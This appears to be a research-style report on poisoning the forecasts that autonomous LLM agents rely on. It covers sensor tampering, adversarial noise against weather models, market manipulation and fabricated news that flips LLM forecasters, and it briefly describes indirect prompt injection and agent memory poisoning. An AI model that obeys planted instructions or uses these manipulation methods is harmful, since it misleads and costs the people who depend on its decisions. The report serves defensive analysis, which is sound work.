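# Manipulated forecasts and autonomous agents: how outside signals are poisoned and how to detect a provider's drift

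## How an agent comes to depend on a forecast provider

A forecast provider is an organisation that sells or publishes estimates of future events, such as tomorrow's rain, next week's electricity price or the chance that a borrower will default. Examples include weather services, rating agencies and market-data firms. Their customers used to be people, who read the estimates and used their own judgement. Now a customer can also be an autonomous agent, which is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind modern chatbots, to plan and carry out a task over many steps with little human supervision. The agent can call outside tools and keep notes for later.

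Such an agent can observe little of the world directly, so it depends on outside parties for anything recent. Anyone who can alter what those parties send can alter what the agent does without breaking into it. In this report, *provider* means any outside party whose forecasts or data an agent uses, and *signal* means one output of a provider as the agent receives it, such as a probability, price or rating. *Manipulation* means any deliberate distortion of a signal to change someone's decision.

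In an invented example, an agent manages the electricity supply of a small factory. Each evening it asks a provider for the probability that the price of power will spike the next day. If the answer is 0.20 or more, the agent buys backup power for $200. If the price spikes and the factory has no backup, it loses $1,000.

### The path of a signal

The provider estimates the probability of a spike from data such as temperatures at weather stations, the output of wind farms, yesterday's prices, and news that a power station is closing for repairs. Someone can distort the signal at this first stage, without the provider knowing, by tampering with an instrument, trading to move a price, or planting a false story.

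The provider feeds the material it gathers to a forecasting model that it has trained on past data. An outsider can plant false records in the training data or in the documents the model uses to make a forecast. Both are *poisoning*, which means planting false material in what a provider or an agent reads to change its output. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, mostly uses the word more narrowly, for attacks on a model's training. The provider's own staff can do more than any outsider, since they can replace the model, change a setting, or adjust the number just before it goes out.

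The provider then delivers the forecast to the agent. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can change what a tool returns to an agent but cannot access the agent's instructions or internal state. They rate this attack as most feasible where agents pick third-party tools by reading the tools' descriptions, or draw on document stores that accept user contributions, and less feasible where the agent runs in a closed environment with fixed data connections.

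*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical application into eight stages. A user sets a task. A controlling program finds out which tools are available and sends the LLM a prompt, and the LLM may look things up in a document store or in the agent's memory. The LLM returns a plan of tool calls, which the controlling program executes. The program pastes the results into a final prompt, and the LLM writes an answer, which goes to the user. The middle stages can repeat many times. In the factory's case, the provider's 0.12 arrives when the controlling program runs the call. From then on, it is a few characters of text among retrieved news, old notes and instructions, and an error in any of that surrounding text can change how the LLM reads the number.

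To test how readily models accept false information, Zhan and colleagues gave five models claims to check, along with ten retrieved passages, and replaced some of the passages with false ones. Without false passages, the models got 7.9% of claims wrong. With one false passage in ten, 40.2% of their definite verdicts were wrong, rising to 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. The five models all date from 2024, so these rates are out of date, and the agents in the study could not consult an independent source. Still, a better model would not obviously help the factory, because a bare forecast of 0.25 has no details to check for contradictions, as a news story does.

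In the last stage of dependence, the forecasts shape the agent's memory. After a week of high forecasts, the agent may write itself a note that spikes are common in October, then in November treat that note as something it already knows. Zhang and colleagues describe a medical agent whose long-term memory contains a falsified patient record planted by an attacker. When a clinician later asks about a dose, the agent reasons correctly from the false record to a dangerous answer. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of the field, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain more generally that persistent context and multi-step tool use can turn a small compromise into the failure of a whole course of action.

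### Four explanations for the same change

Suppose the provider's probabilities stayed near 0.10 through September and are now around 0.25. The agent, which used to buy backup rarely, now buys it every day. At least four things could explain the higher probabilities.

The provider may have made an honest error. For example, a weather station may have failed and the model treated the missing readings as extreme cold. NIST notes that flaws in design and implementation cause failures such as inaccuracy even without an adversary, and an honest error is a sensible first guess for most unusual forecast values.

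The world may have changed. If a large power station has shut and spikes have become more frequent, 0.25 is the right answer. The agent should then go on buying, and an operator who cut off the provider would harm the factory.

The provider may also have made a *silent change*, meaning an unannounced change to its model or data. Even if the new model is better, the operator's record of past performance comes from a model that no longer produces the forecasts.

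The last possibility is manipulation, by the provider or by someone upstream of it who profits when factories buy backup power.

Zhang and colleagues group several of these under "model drift", which covers shifting inputs as well as online updates, refreshed document indexes and altered configurations. That term is too broad for an operator, because a shift in the inputs may only reflect a real change in the weather. Here, *drift* means a lasting change in a provider's outputs that the events being forecast do not explain, whatever its cause. The failed weather station, the new model and the manipulation count as drift under this definition, but the closed power station does not.

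Waiting for outcomes separates a changed world from the other explanations, but slowly. If spikes hit 10% of days, the factory should expect three in thirty days, and if they hit 25%, it should expect seven or eight. Suppose five arrive. If the days are independent, that result has about a one-in-ten chance under either rate, so a month of observation can leave the operator unable to tell which rate is right. Outcomes alone also can't distinguish honest error from manipulation, since a careless provider and a dishonest one can produce the same wrong numbers. The categories overlap, too. A provider that passes on a poisoned feed in good faith is making an honest error, while the person who poisoned the feed is manipulating the agent through it. Likewise, a silent change may be innocent or may be how the manipulation was done.

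### False evidence and planted instructions

Most writing on the security of agents concerns a different attack, prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's LLM that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the LLM to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him, and the LLM may follow it. Security people call this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker doesn't interact with the system directly, but writes something that it will later read. The attack works because current LLMs enforce no boundary between instructions and data, and predict what comes next from both as text.

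False evidence can mislead an agent without any such confusion. If the factory's agent obeys a hidden command to buy backup power whatever the forecast, it has malfunctioned. If it buys backup power after reading a false report that a power station has failed, it has done what its owner wanted, but on the basis of something untrue.

To defend against planted instructions, Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether a tool's output has the expected fields, data types and length, and whether it contains imperative language where there should only be data. A forecast falsely raised from 0.12 to 0.25 passes all of these checks. David C puts more weight on restricting what an LLM can do after it has read untrusted material. That is good advice for an agent that reads strangers' email, but the factory's agent's job is to spend $200 based on an outside number, which is all a manipulator of forecasts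 wants it to do. A spending limit would contain the damage but wouldn't reveal that the number was false.

Sources differ on how to separate prompt injection from poisoning. NIST classifies the poisoning of an agent's document store as indirect prompt injection, while Xu and colleagues list injection and poisoning as separate threats. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* describes a scheme that sorts attacks by target, in which hidden instructions target the agent's perception, slanted content targets its reasoning, and poisoned documents target its memory. The disagreement is understandable because one web page can contain both false information and a command. From here on, this report covers false evidence.

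### Calibration and the Brier score

A single day can't show whether a probability forecast is wrong, because a 0.20 chance of a spike is compatible with both a spike and no spike. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. One can check it by collecting the days on which the provider gave the same probability and comparing that probability with the fraction of those days that had a spike.

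- Days with a forecast of 0.20: 50
- Spikes on those days: 10
- Observed frequency: 10 / 50 = 0.20, so the forecasts are calibrated at this level

Calibration alone is a weak test. If spikes hit one day in ten, a provider that answers 0.10 every evening is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone tell dangerous days from safe ones. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell those days apart. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a spike, 0 for none), averaged over forecasts, and lower is better.

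- Monday, forecast 0.20, no spike: (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04
- Tuesday, forecast 0.70, spike: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09
- Brier score: (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

The provider that always answers 0.10 scores 0.09 over the long run (0.81 on a tenth of the days, 0.01 on the rest).

If the true probability of a spike is *p* and the provider states *q*, the expected score for that day is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is unavoidable uncertainty, and the second is the penalty for misstatement. Honesty therefore gives the best expected score, but a slight misstatement adds very little penalty. Stating 0.21 when the true probability is 0.15 adds 0.0036 to the expected score.

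### Why the agent buys at 0.20

The factory's threshold comes from the cost-loss model, a standard tool in weather forecasting that the researchers behind *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, trace to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. *Predictability and economic value*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, lays out the same four cases for a user who worries about ice on the road. For the factory they are:

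| | Spike | No spike |
|---|---|---|
| Buy backup | $200 | $200 |
| Do not buy | $1,000 | $0 |

If protection costs *C*, the loss without it is *L*, and the event has probability *p*, then buying protection costs *C* whatever happens, and not buying costs *pL* on average. Buying is at least as good when *C* ≤ *pL*, so **the agent should buy when *p* is at least *C*/*L***. For the factory, this threshold is 200 / 1,000 = 0.20. At exactly 0.20 the two choices cost the same on average, and the agent buys by convention. The rule assumes that backup removes the whole loss and that the owner cares only about average cost. An owner whom a single $1,000 loss could ruin would buy at a lower probability.

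It also assumes that the stated number is the true probability. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that the threshold is optimal if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. An agent that compares the provider's number with 0.20 and has no information about the provider's reliability takes the forecast "at face value", in the phrase of *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015).

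Suppose again that spikes hit one day in ten. Without a forecast, the agent should never buy, because buying every day costs $200 a day, while never buying loses $100 a day on average. With a perfect forecast, it would buy only before spikes and spend an average of $20 a day. A provider can therefore save the factory at most $80 a day. But if a provider states a spike probability of 0.25 every evening, the agent buys every day and spends $200 a day, twice what it would have lost on average with no provider.

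### Accuracy and influence

A provider that did this every evening would soon have a visibly poor score, so a patient manipulator would do it only on selected days. Suppose someone who profits from sales of backup power picks twenty days in a year when the true probability is 0.15 and gets the provider to state 0.21. On each of those days, the agent buys backup power it would otherwise not have bought, and the seller receives $4,000 in total. The factory should have paid at most $150 a day, so it has overpaid by $1,000 in all. The provider's expected Brier score for the year rises by only about 0.0002, far too little to distinguish from chance.

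NIST draws the same distinction among attacks on machine-learning models. Poisoning that degrades a model overall usually shows up in standard performance measures. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen cases, and NIST calls it "notoriously challenging" to defend against. The research NIST reviews mostly concerns attacks on the training of classifiers, often of images, so the methods may not carry over to forecasts. But an average over many forecasts still dilutes an error that affects only a few of them.

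Large errors can also be harmless. If the provider states 0.02 on a day when the truth is 0.12, it adds 0.01 to that day's expected score, nearly three times the penalty for the profitable lie above. The agent still does the same thing, because both numbers are below 0.20. The size of an error matters less to the factory than whether the error crosses the threshold. The provider's other customers have different thresholds. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a user whose protection costs a tenth of the loss and who should act above 0.10. That user would buy protection at both 0.15 and 0.21, and would have no reason to complain. Moving the forecast from 0.15 to 0.21 changes the decisions only of customers whose cost-to-loss ratio falls between the two numbers.

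Comparing a provider's past forecasts with what later happened measures its accuracy but not its *influence*, which is how much the agent's decisions would differ if the provider were removed or replaced. Measuring influence requires a separate experiment on the agent.

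## Tampering with the measurements and market prices behind a forecast

If someone has altered the temperatures or prices that go into a forecast, even an honest provider with a good model will send the agent a false probability, such as 0.21 when the true probability is 0.15.

Suppose the factory's provider takes the evening temperature from a single weather station. It has learned, correctly, that prices spike after 25% of freezing evenings and 8% of other evenings. In a year with 40 freezing evenings, it forecasts 0.25 forty times, and about ten spikes follow. Now suppose a seller of backup power chills the sensor on ten mild evenings. The provider forecasts 0.25 on those evenings too, and the agent pays $200 each time to avoid an average loss of $80, which wastes $1,200 over the year. Anyone who later checks the provider's calibration will find about 11 spikes in the 50 days with a forecast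 of 0.25, or 22%, which is close enough to 25% to attribute to chance. Inspecting the model wouldn't reveal a problem either, because the model is working properly.

### The temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport

Something similar may have happened in Paris in April 2026, although any profit would have come from bets rather than backup power. Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a future event happens and nothing if it doesn't. One series of contracts was on the highest temperature in Paris each day. Polymarket settled them with readings from a single station at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national weather service, Météo-France.

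On the evening of 6 April, the temperature at the station rose by four degrees in twelve minutes and dropped again five minutes later, according to Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). The spike lifted the day's recorded maximum to 22 °C, after an afternoon that had averaged 18 °C according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (2026). The temperature spiked again on 15 April, jumping from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes after a late-afternoon peak of 18.8 °C, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*.

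Each spike changed which contracts paid out. Kennedy and colleagues report that one bettor won $14,000 on 6 April and another won $20,000 on 15 April, though other outlets give figures a few thousand dollars higher. Bets on the two days' contracts totaled about $1.4 million, and each contract drew more than double the usual volume for a Paris temperature contract that month. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), a Greek newspaper report based on coverage by the French broadcaster BFMTV, adds that the account that won on 6 April was only a few days old. It also cites the blockchain-analysis firm Bubblemaps, which found that a trader bought in shortly before the second spike and made a 180-fold return.

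Weather enthusiasts from Infoclimat, a French climate association, were the first to notice. They flagged the 6 April reading of 22 °C that same evening because the afternoon had been at 18 °C. Zonebourse's *Pourquoi un capteur météo français est au cœur d'un scandale crypto* reports that the surrounding stations stayed near 18 °C throughout. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist, also alerted Météo-France. He watches the station because his firm certifies insurance policies there that pay out automatically under set weather conditions. He pointed out that humidity had plunged at the same moment as the second spike. Heating a pocket of air lowers its relative humidity, so the drop is consistent with a heater beside the sensor. A mass of warm, dry air could also cause the drop, but it should have warmed the neighbouring stations too.

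Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station, and the agency then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data-processing system. Polymarket took no part in the inspection or the complaint. On 19 April it moved its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget airport. Ta Nea reports that it made no public announcement and did not reverse the payouts. Critics objected that the contracts still depended on a single source.

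The readings, the payouts and the complaint are documented. The claim that someone heated the sensor is plausible but unproven, and the battery-powered hairdryer mentioned in much of the coverage is a guess by a meteorologist and forum members. Clubic describes a station beside a public road, behind a one-metre fence, with no camera. A stranger could therefore have reached the sensor, but this doesn't show that one did. As of late April, the police had arrested nobody, and the owner of the winning account was unknown. France ordered network operators to block Polymarket in July, but over illegal betting (Lellouche, 2026, *En bloquant Polymarket, les autorités françaises censurent une source d'information*), so the order doesn't settle what happened to the sensor.

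If it was tampering, it worked because the contracts depended on a daily maximum, which one brief reading can set. A rise of four degrees for a quarter of an hour would have moved the day's average by only about 0.04 °C. The reading also distorted the official record, so a forecaster who predicted a high of 19 °C for 15 April was probably right about the weather but wrong according to the data. A false measurement can therefore corrupt both the forecasts that start from it and the outcomes that people later use to score them.

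### Small changes across a weather model's inputs

Sudden jumps in the Paris readings exposed the tampering. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) examines whether an attacker could mislead GenCast, Google's AI weather model, with changes too small to stand out. Like other global models, GenCast works from grids of best estimates covering the whole planet, which weather services produce by merging reports from satellites, balloons, ships, aircraft and ground stations. GenCast uses the two most recent grids to predict the next one, then feeds its prediction back in to forecast further ahead.

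Imgrund and colleagues gave their hypothetical attacker *white-box* access, meaning full knowledge of the model's design and of the numerical parameters it learned in training. The attacker can then calculate how each input affects the output and make many tiny changes that all push the forecast the same way. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out. The attacker could also alter the merged grid, within a strict limit on the size of the changes, based on what control of one satellite might allow. About a hundred satellites feed the European forecasting centre's system, so an average one accounts for over 1% of the error in the observations. To be cautious, the researchers capped the added noise at 0.25% of the normal error in the grid.

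The researchers picked 100 large cities and a random moment in 2022 for each, then altered the input grids from two days earlier. On average, noise of about 0.08% was enough to make GenCast predict extreme wind or heat that wasn't coming, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. At the full 0.25%, the attack added 30.7 metres per second to the forecast wind, 24.6 °C to the temperature, or 221 mm to the rain over twelve hours. The researchers could also hide real disasters. When they replayed the days before Cyclone Amphan in 2020, the altered forecast showed the storm dropping its rain over the sea. In a replay of Hurricane Katrina, they moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans.

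The paper's abstract describes the attack as changing "less than 0.1 % of the measurements", but the experiments measured the amount of noise added relative to the normal error. The attacker changed many values very slightly rather than replacing one reading in a thousand with a false one.

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether the attacks could be detected by a defender with better information than any real one has. They assumed that the natural error never varies in size and that the defender knows its size exactly. A standard statistical test for excess noise caught 3.07% of the wind attacks, 2.96% of the temperature attacks and 0.20% of the rain attacks. Two older attack methods needed far more noise to produce the same false forecasts, and the test caught them over 95% of the time in five of six cases. The researchers conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence. That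 seems too strong, since they tried only one kind of test, which measures noise in the inputs and does not examine the forecast itself. They also discuss checking extreme forecasts against a conventional physics-based model, but point out that nobody would run the check when an attack had hidden a storm.

The result assumes white-box access, which an attacker can get for GenCast because Google has published the model, as other developers have published theirs. Against a private model, the attacker would have to learn by trial and error. A weather model takes in new data only every twelve hours, so even 1,000 trials, which is few for such an attack, would take about 500 days. An attacker could instead build an imitation of the model from its published forecasts and practise on that, but this would also be slow. The factory's provider probably keeps its price model private, but if it takes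 its wind and temperature forecasts from a public weather model, an attacker could attack that part of the chain with full knowledge of the model.

Other assumptions are harder to meet. A real attacker controls some instruments, not the merged grid, and merging might dilute or distort the changes. Weather services also issue new forecasts continually, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until someone acted on it. The researchers think the attack is beyond ordinary criminals and more suited to a state. But they were trying to make the forecast show hurricanes. Someone who wanted to move the factory's forecast from 0.15 to 0.21 would need a much smaller shift in the predicted weather, and in these experiments smaller shifts took less noise.

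*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) targeted forecasts for particular places, also assuming white-box access. The team trained the two weather models it attacked, CLCRN on North American data and FourCastNet on global data. For temperature, the goal was to move the forecast at a chosen location by 9 to 10 degrees without changing the forecast elsewhere. That is about five times FourCastNet's average error in normal use, which was 1.8 degrees. FABLE hides most of its changes in fine local detail and leaves the broad weather pattern almost untouched.

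FABLE's altered inputs stayed closer to the originals than those from any of five rival methods. On the North American temperature data, FABLE came about as close to its target as the best rival and disturbed the rest of the forecast about half as much. It did worse on the global temperature data, where one rival came closer to the target and disturbed the rest of the forecast less.

Deng and colleagues tested three general-purpose anomaly detectors on the altered global temperature inputs. The weakest caught 7% of them. The strongest, a method called isolation forest, caught 95%, compared with 3% in the GenCast study. But only 65% of the inputs it flagged had been altered. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, the detector must have flagged about half of the clean ones. An operator with that many false alarms would soon start ignoring them.

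### Forecasting models for prices, demand and sales

Providers outside meteorology increasingly use *time-series foundation models*, which learn from many kinds of numerical records and can then forecast new ones, such as a factory's electricity use, without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models on eight datasets. They ran white-box attacks on four of the models and *black-box* attacks on all six. In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs and see the resulting forecasts but knows nothing about the model's internals.

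These are their results for the electricity data. Each number is the increase in forecast error as a multiple of the model's normal error, so 1.00 means the error doubled.

| Model | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.25 | 1.45 |
| TabPFN-TS | not run | 0.53 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Chronos | not run | 0.05 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.00 |

TimesFM was by far the most fragile model. On solar-power data, its error rose by almost 49 times its normal size. The other three models in the white-box tests never averaged an increase above 1.63 times normal error on any dataset, so the headline figure of errors "up to 50 times higher" applies only to TimesFM. The attacks were also much less subtle than the one on GenCast. The averages cover attacks that altered between a quarter and all of the past values the model received. To rewrite even a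 quarter of a provider's price history, an attacker must already have broken into a system that holds or supplies the data.

The most recent values in a model's input history had the most effect on its forecast, so an attacker gains most by tampering with the latest data, which a provider has had the least time to check. A longer history made ordinary forecasts more accurate but also made attacks more damaging. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the history from 128 to 512 values and altered half of it, the error under white-box attack grew more than sevenfold.

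### Prices that other systems read as forecasts

A prediction market produces a forecast as a by-product of trading. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 20 cents, the traders are in effect giving the event a 20% chance. Media around the world already use Polymarket's odds as information, which is why Lellouche describes the French block as censorship of a source. An agent can read the same odds through a data feed and act on them.

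The obvious way to move such a price is to trade. Suppose a market existed on whether power prices would spike tomorrow, and the fair price was $0.15. A seller of backup power buys contracts until the price reaches $0.21, just before the factory's agent checks it. If that takes 5,000 contracts at an average of $0.18, she overpays by $0.03 on each and should expect to lose $150. That is hardly worth it for one factory's $200 purchase, but if fifty factories use the same price and each buys that much, she sells $10,000 of backup power for the same expected loss.

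Other traders have a reason to stop her, since they can profit by selling a contract worth $0.15 for $0.21. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reviews the evidence that such trading corrects manipulated prices. In a theoretical model by Hanson and Oprea, a manipulator's losses reward better-informed traders and can even make the price more accurate. In laboratory markets, participants expected manipulators' bids to be biased and discounted their orders, and prices remained as accurate as before. Rhode and Strumpf studied manipulation attempts in real markets and found that prices moved briefly and then returned.

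This is good evidence that it is hard to keep prices distorted for long in a heavily traded market. But a ten-minute distortion can still mislead an agent that reads the price once each evening, if the reading falls within those ten minutes. Correction also depends on traders who are awake and have money to commit, and a small market on regional electricity prices might have few of them.

A trader can also profit by changing the event a contract depends on, without manipulating the contract's price. Dai and colleagues studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin finishes a five-minute period at or above its starting price. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price up to that level. In the median period, traders exchanged about 105,000 of these contracts, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency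 exchange. Because the Bitcoin market is so much larger, one would expect it to be safe from manipulation by people holding the contract.

The researchers compared trading before and after the contract opened on 12 February 2026. Net orders on Binance in the final ten seconds rose by about 50%. The increase was nearly four times as large when the contract was close to even, which is when a small push decides the result. About a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds after a close contest ended. Price moves caused by real news tend to last, so the reversal suggests that many of the orders carried no information about Bitcoin's value.

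The researchers then classed the 10% of periods with the most unusual last-second orders, about 1,600 in all, as manipulated. In ordinary periods, a side that the market gave at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time. In the periods classed as manipulated, when the late orders ran against that side, it lost 34% of the time, far more than the 10% or less that the price implied. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the periods, since large late orders will overturn some results whatever the motive behind them.

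The researchers identified 821 accounts, out of roughly 243,000, that together made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and broke even in the rest. Ordinary retail traders lost $7.6 million in the same periods. The researchers picked out these accounts by their profits and had no direct evidence of intent, so a few of the owners may have just been lucky. The main innocent explanation is hedging, because a firm that has sold contracts might buy Bitcoin to offset its risk. But a firm would normally build up a hedge gradually, and it has almost nothing left to hedge once one side is nearly certain to win. The late orders came in a single burst and reversed contests that were already nearly decided.

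The most persuasive evidence came from a rule change in August 2026, when Polymarket stopped settling the contract on a single price and began to use an average, which from 14 August covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The burst of late orders then largely disappeared. In the 79 days before the change, the researchers' method had identified 921 accounts with $7.4 million in profits from manipulated periods. The same accounts made $8,000 in the 79 days afterwards. Accounts chosen for their past winnings would tend to do worse later anyway, but that doesn't explain the drop in late orders.

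Polymarket was already combining prices from many exchanges before August, but this did not prevent the manipulation. When the price moves on one large exchange, traders who profit from price gaps quickly move prices on the others to match, so the combined price moves too. Averaging five exchanges at a single instant therefore protects an agent much less than averaging five independent prices would.

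The older research and the Bitcoin study don't really conflict. Traders can correct a false price on an election because a manipulator who bids up a candidate usually can't change the result. They can't rely on this when the manipulator can change the outcome. Even well-informed traders push a price towards what the contract will pay, which may not match what actually happened. On 15 April, a trader who knew that someone was about to heat the sensor at Charles de Gaulle would have bet on 22 °C. That bet would have made the price a less accurate forecast of the weather, even though it brought the price closer to the payout.

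## Fabricated news and the forecasts of language models

Some providers now produce forecasts with language models that search the news, and anyone who can publish an article online can add it to the material these models search. A seller of backup power who can't reach a temperature sensor, or afford to push up a market price, could instead publish a false report that a power station near the factory has failed.

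People have good reason to use language models for forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the few people whose predictions are consistently better than the crowd's. ForecastBench is the institute's continuing test of forecasts about real events. The forecasting company Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison come from a single round in 2024, a weakness the institute also acknowledges.

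### From a question to a probability

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, set out a design that later systems have kept in outline. If the question is whether the price of power will spike tomorrow, the program works like this:

1. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones, such as whether any power station is out of service, and writes search queries for them.
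2. A news service returns articles that match the queries.
3. A model rates how relevant each article is to the question, and the program drops those with low ratings.
4. A model summarises the articles that remain.
5. A model reads the summaries, writes out its reasoning and states a probability. The program repeats this step several times, because the answers vary.
6. The program combines the answers into one forecast, for example by taking the median, which is the middle value.

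Newer systems leave more of the searching to the model. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several agents search independently and choose each query based on what the last one returned. A supervising model then looks for disagreements among the agents and runs further searches to settle them. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that xAI took a simpler approach with its Grok model, giving it search tools, having it make eight forecasts and averaging them.

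A provider can't protect itself by turning off search, because much of its forecasts' accuracy comes from the news. On questions from prediction markets, searching improved the AIA Forecaster's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085.

A planted article is more likely than genuine news to pass the retrieval step and the relevance filter, because its author wrote it with the question in mind. In one set of tests, a model gave planted articles an average relevance of 5.8 out of 6 and genuine articles 3.4. After the filter, no step checks whether an article is true. The summary repeats the invented event as fact, and all the repeated forecasts start from the same summaries. Combining the forecasts reduces random variation but does not remove an error they all share.

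### Tests on small models

Those relevance ratings come from *The Corroboration Illusion*, a September preprint by Lu and Zhang (2026). They assume an attacker who can publish articles but can't see the forecaster's queries or tamper with its model. They used 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. To stop the forecaster from reading about the outcome, they let it retrieve only articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date. They had a language model write false articles and added these to their own copy of the collection, so none of them appeared on the web.

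Lu and Zhang built three forecasters on open models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They ran each one twice with nothing changed to measure its *noise floor*, the variation that appears without any attack. Between the two runs, 12% of the simplest forecaster's forecasts crossed 0.5. Because adding any relevant article might shift a forecast, they also ran a placebo test with five balanced articles per question. These articles alone lifted 30% of the simplest forecaster's low forecasts above 0.5.

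The main measure was the flip rate. Among forecasts that began on the opposite side of 0.5 from the one the attacker wanted, it is the share that crossed over. When the attacker wanted a higher probability, the simplest forecaster gave these results:

| False articles per question | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |

Five false articles raised the flip rate by 44 percentage points more than the placebo did. Lu and Zhang report no placebo test with a single article, so it is harder to say how much of the 56% to discount. Some shifts were extreme. The forecaster's probability that Nice would win the French football league rose from 0.25 to 0.85, while the prediction market stood at 0.01.

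The factory's agent has a threshold below 0.5, so it would react to smaller shifts. A single false article raised the average forecast by 0.13, which is enough to move a forecast of 0.10 past 0.20.

Lu and Zhang also targeted each original forecast with five fabricated articles pointing the other way. The Brier score of their most accurate news-reading forecaster rose from 0.184 to 0.372, worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. But the forecaster did poorly even without these articles. Only 15% of the questions resolved "yes", so answering 0.15 every time would have scored 0.127, and the market prices scored 0.074. These small models treated almost any article on the topic as strong evidence, whether it was true or not. Better models might have been harder to fool.

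The publisher's name made almost no difference. Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, from obscure websites, or from the most common outlets in the collection, and the average shifts were 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214 respectively. They conclude that the forecaster ignores the source of its information. The program's design may partly explain this, since the model is never instructed to consider the source when it rates and summarises articles.

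A stricter relevance filter made forecasts more vulnerable to fabricated news. The most accurate forecaster tested kept at most five articles instead of ten and had instructions to be wary of speculative reports. Its forecasts were better than the simple version's when there was no attack, but they shifted more under attack. The filter had removed a larger share of the genuine articles than of the false ones, so on average 3.7 of the five articles it kept were false, compared with 4.1 of ten in the simple version.

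### Tests on frontier models

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, a November preprint, Zhang and Stadie (2026) repeated the attack on five much stronger models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20. They asked 183 questions about stock returns, mostly over one or five days, and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic data. They also used published descriptions to rebuild xAI's Grok system and the AIA Forecaster, which Stadie had helped design.

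The researchers first placed one false article at the top of the five passages that a simple forecaster reads. Of the forecasts that had contradicted the article, 82% reversed on the stock questions and 74% on the prediction-market questions. Some reversals happen by chance. When the researchers ran the stock questions twice with no false article, 17% of those forecasts reversed. The lowest reversal rate for any model with the false article was 73%.

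To check that the false claim was responsible, and not just the extra document, Zhang and Stadie replaced the false article with a genuine one from the same weeks. The genuine article changed 22% of the decisions on stocks and 17% of those on prediction-market questions, compared with 64% and 52% for the false article, so the extra document was not the main cause. The comparison doesn't show that models respond more to false news than to true news, because the genuine articles weren't written to answer the questions. In one case, a false report that regulators had fined Disney $2.5 billion turned a forecast gain of 1.4% into a forecast loss of 2.4%, although a good forecaster should react to such a fine if it is real.

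The models could not reliably tell fabricated news from genuine news. Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated articles, but also 46% of the genuine ones. They had learned nothing about those weeks during training, so genuine news was as unfamiliar to them as fabricated news.

The researchers then added the false article to an archive of genuine news and let each system search the archive itself. On stock questions, a simple forecaster that searched once found the article in 17% of its runs, compared with 88% for the rebuilt AIA Forecaster and 90% for the rebuilt Grok system. Several agents with different queries cover more of the archive, which helps them forecast well but also means that one of them usually finds the false article. The table gives the share of opposed forecasts that reversed when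 the systems did their own searching.

| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 33% | 16% | 31% | 30% |
| AIA Forecaster (rebuilt) | 33% | 22% | 63% | 46% |
| Grok system (rebuilt) | 41% | 26% | 74% | 57% |

The first two figures for stocks are the same for different reasons. The article seldom reached the simple forecaster, and most of that forecaster's reversals were noise, since a forecast of a very small gain easily becomes one of a very small loss. The article usually did reach the AIA Forecaster.

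Averaging gave the AIA Forecaster some protection. When the researchers forced the article into its searches, 54% of its opposed stock forecasts reversed, compared with 80% for simple forecasters using the same models. Most of the protection came from how much each agent read, because the false article was one of about 22 passages instead of one of five. When the system ran on Grok 4.20, the protection disappeared and 96% of the forecasts reversed.

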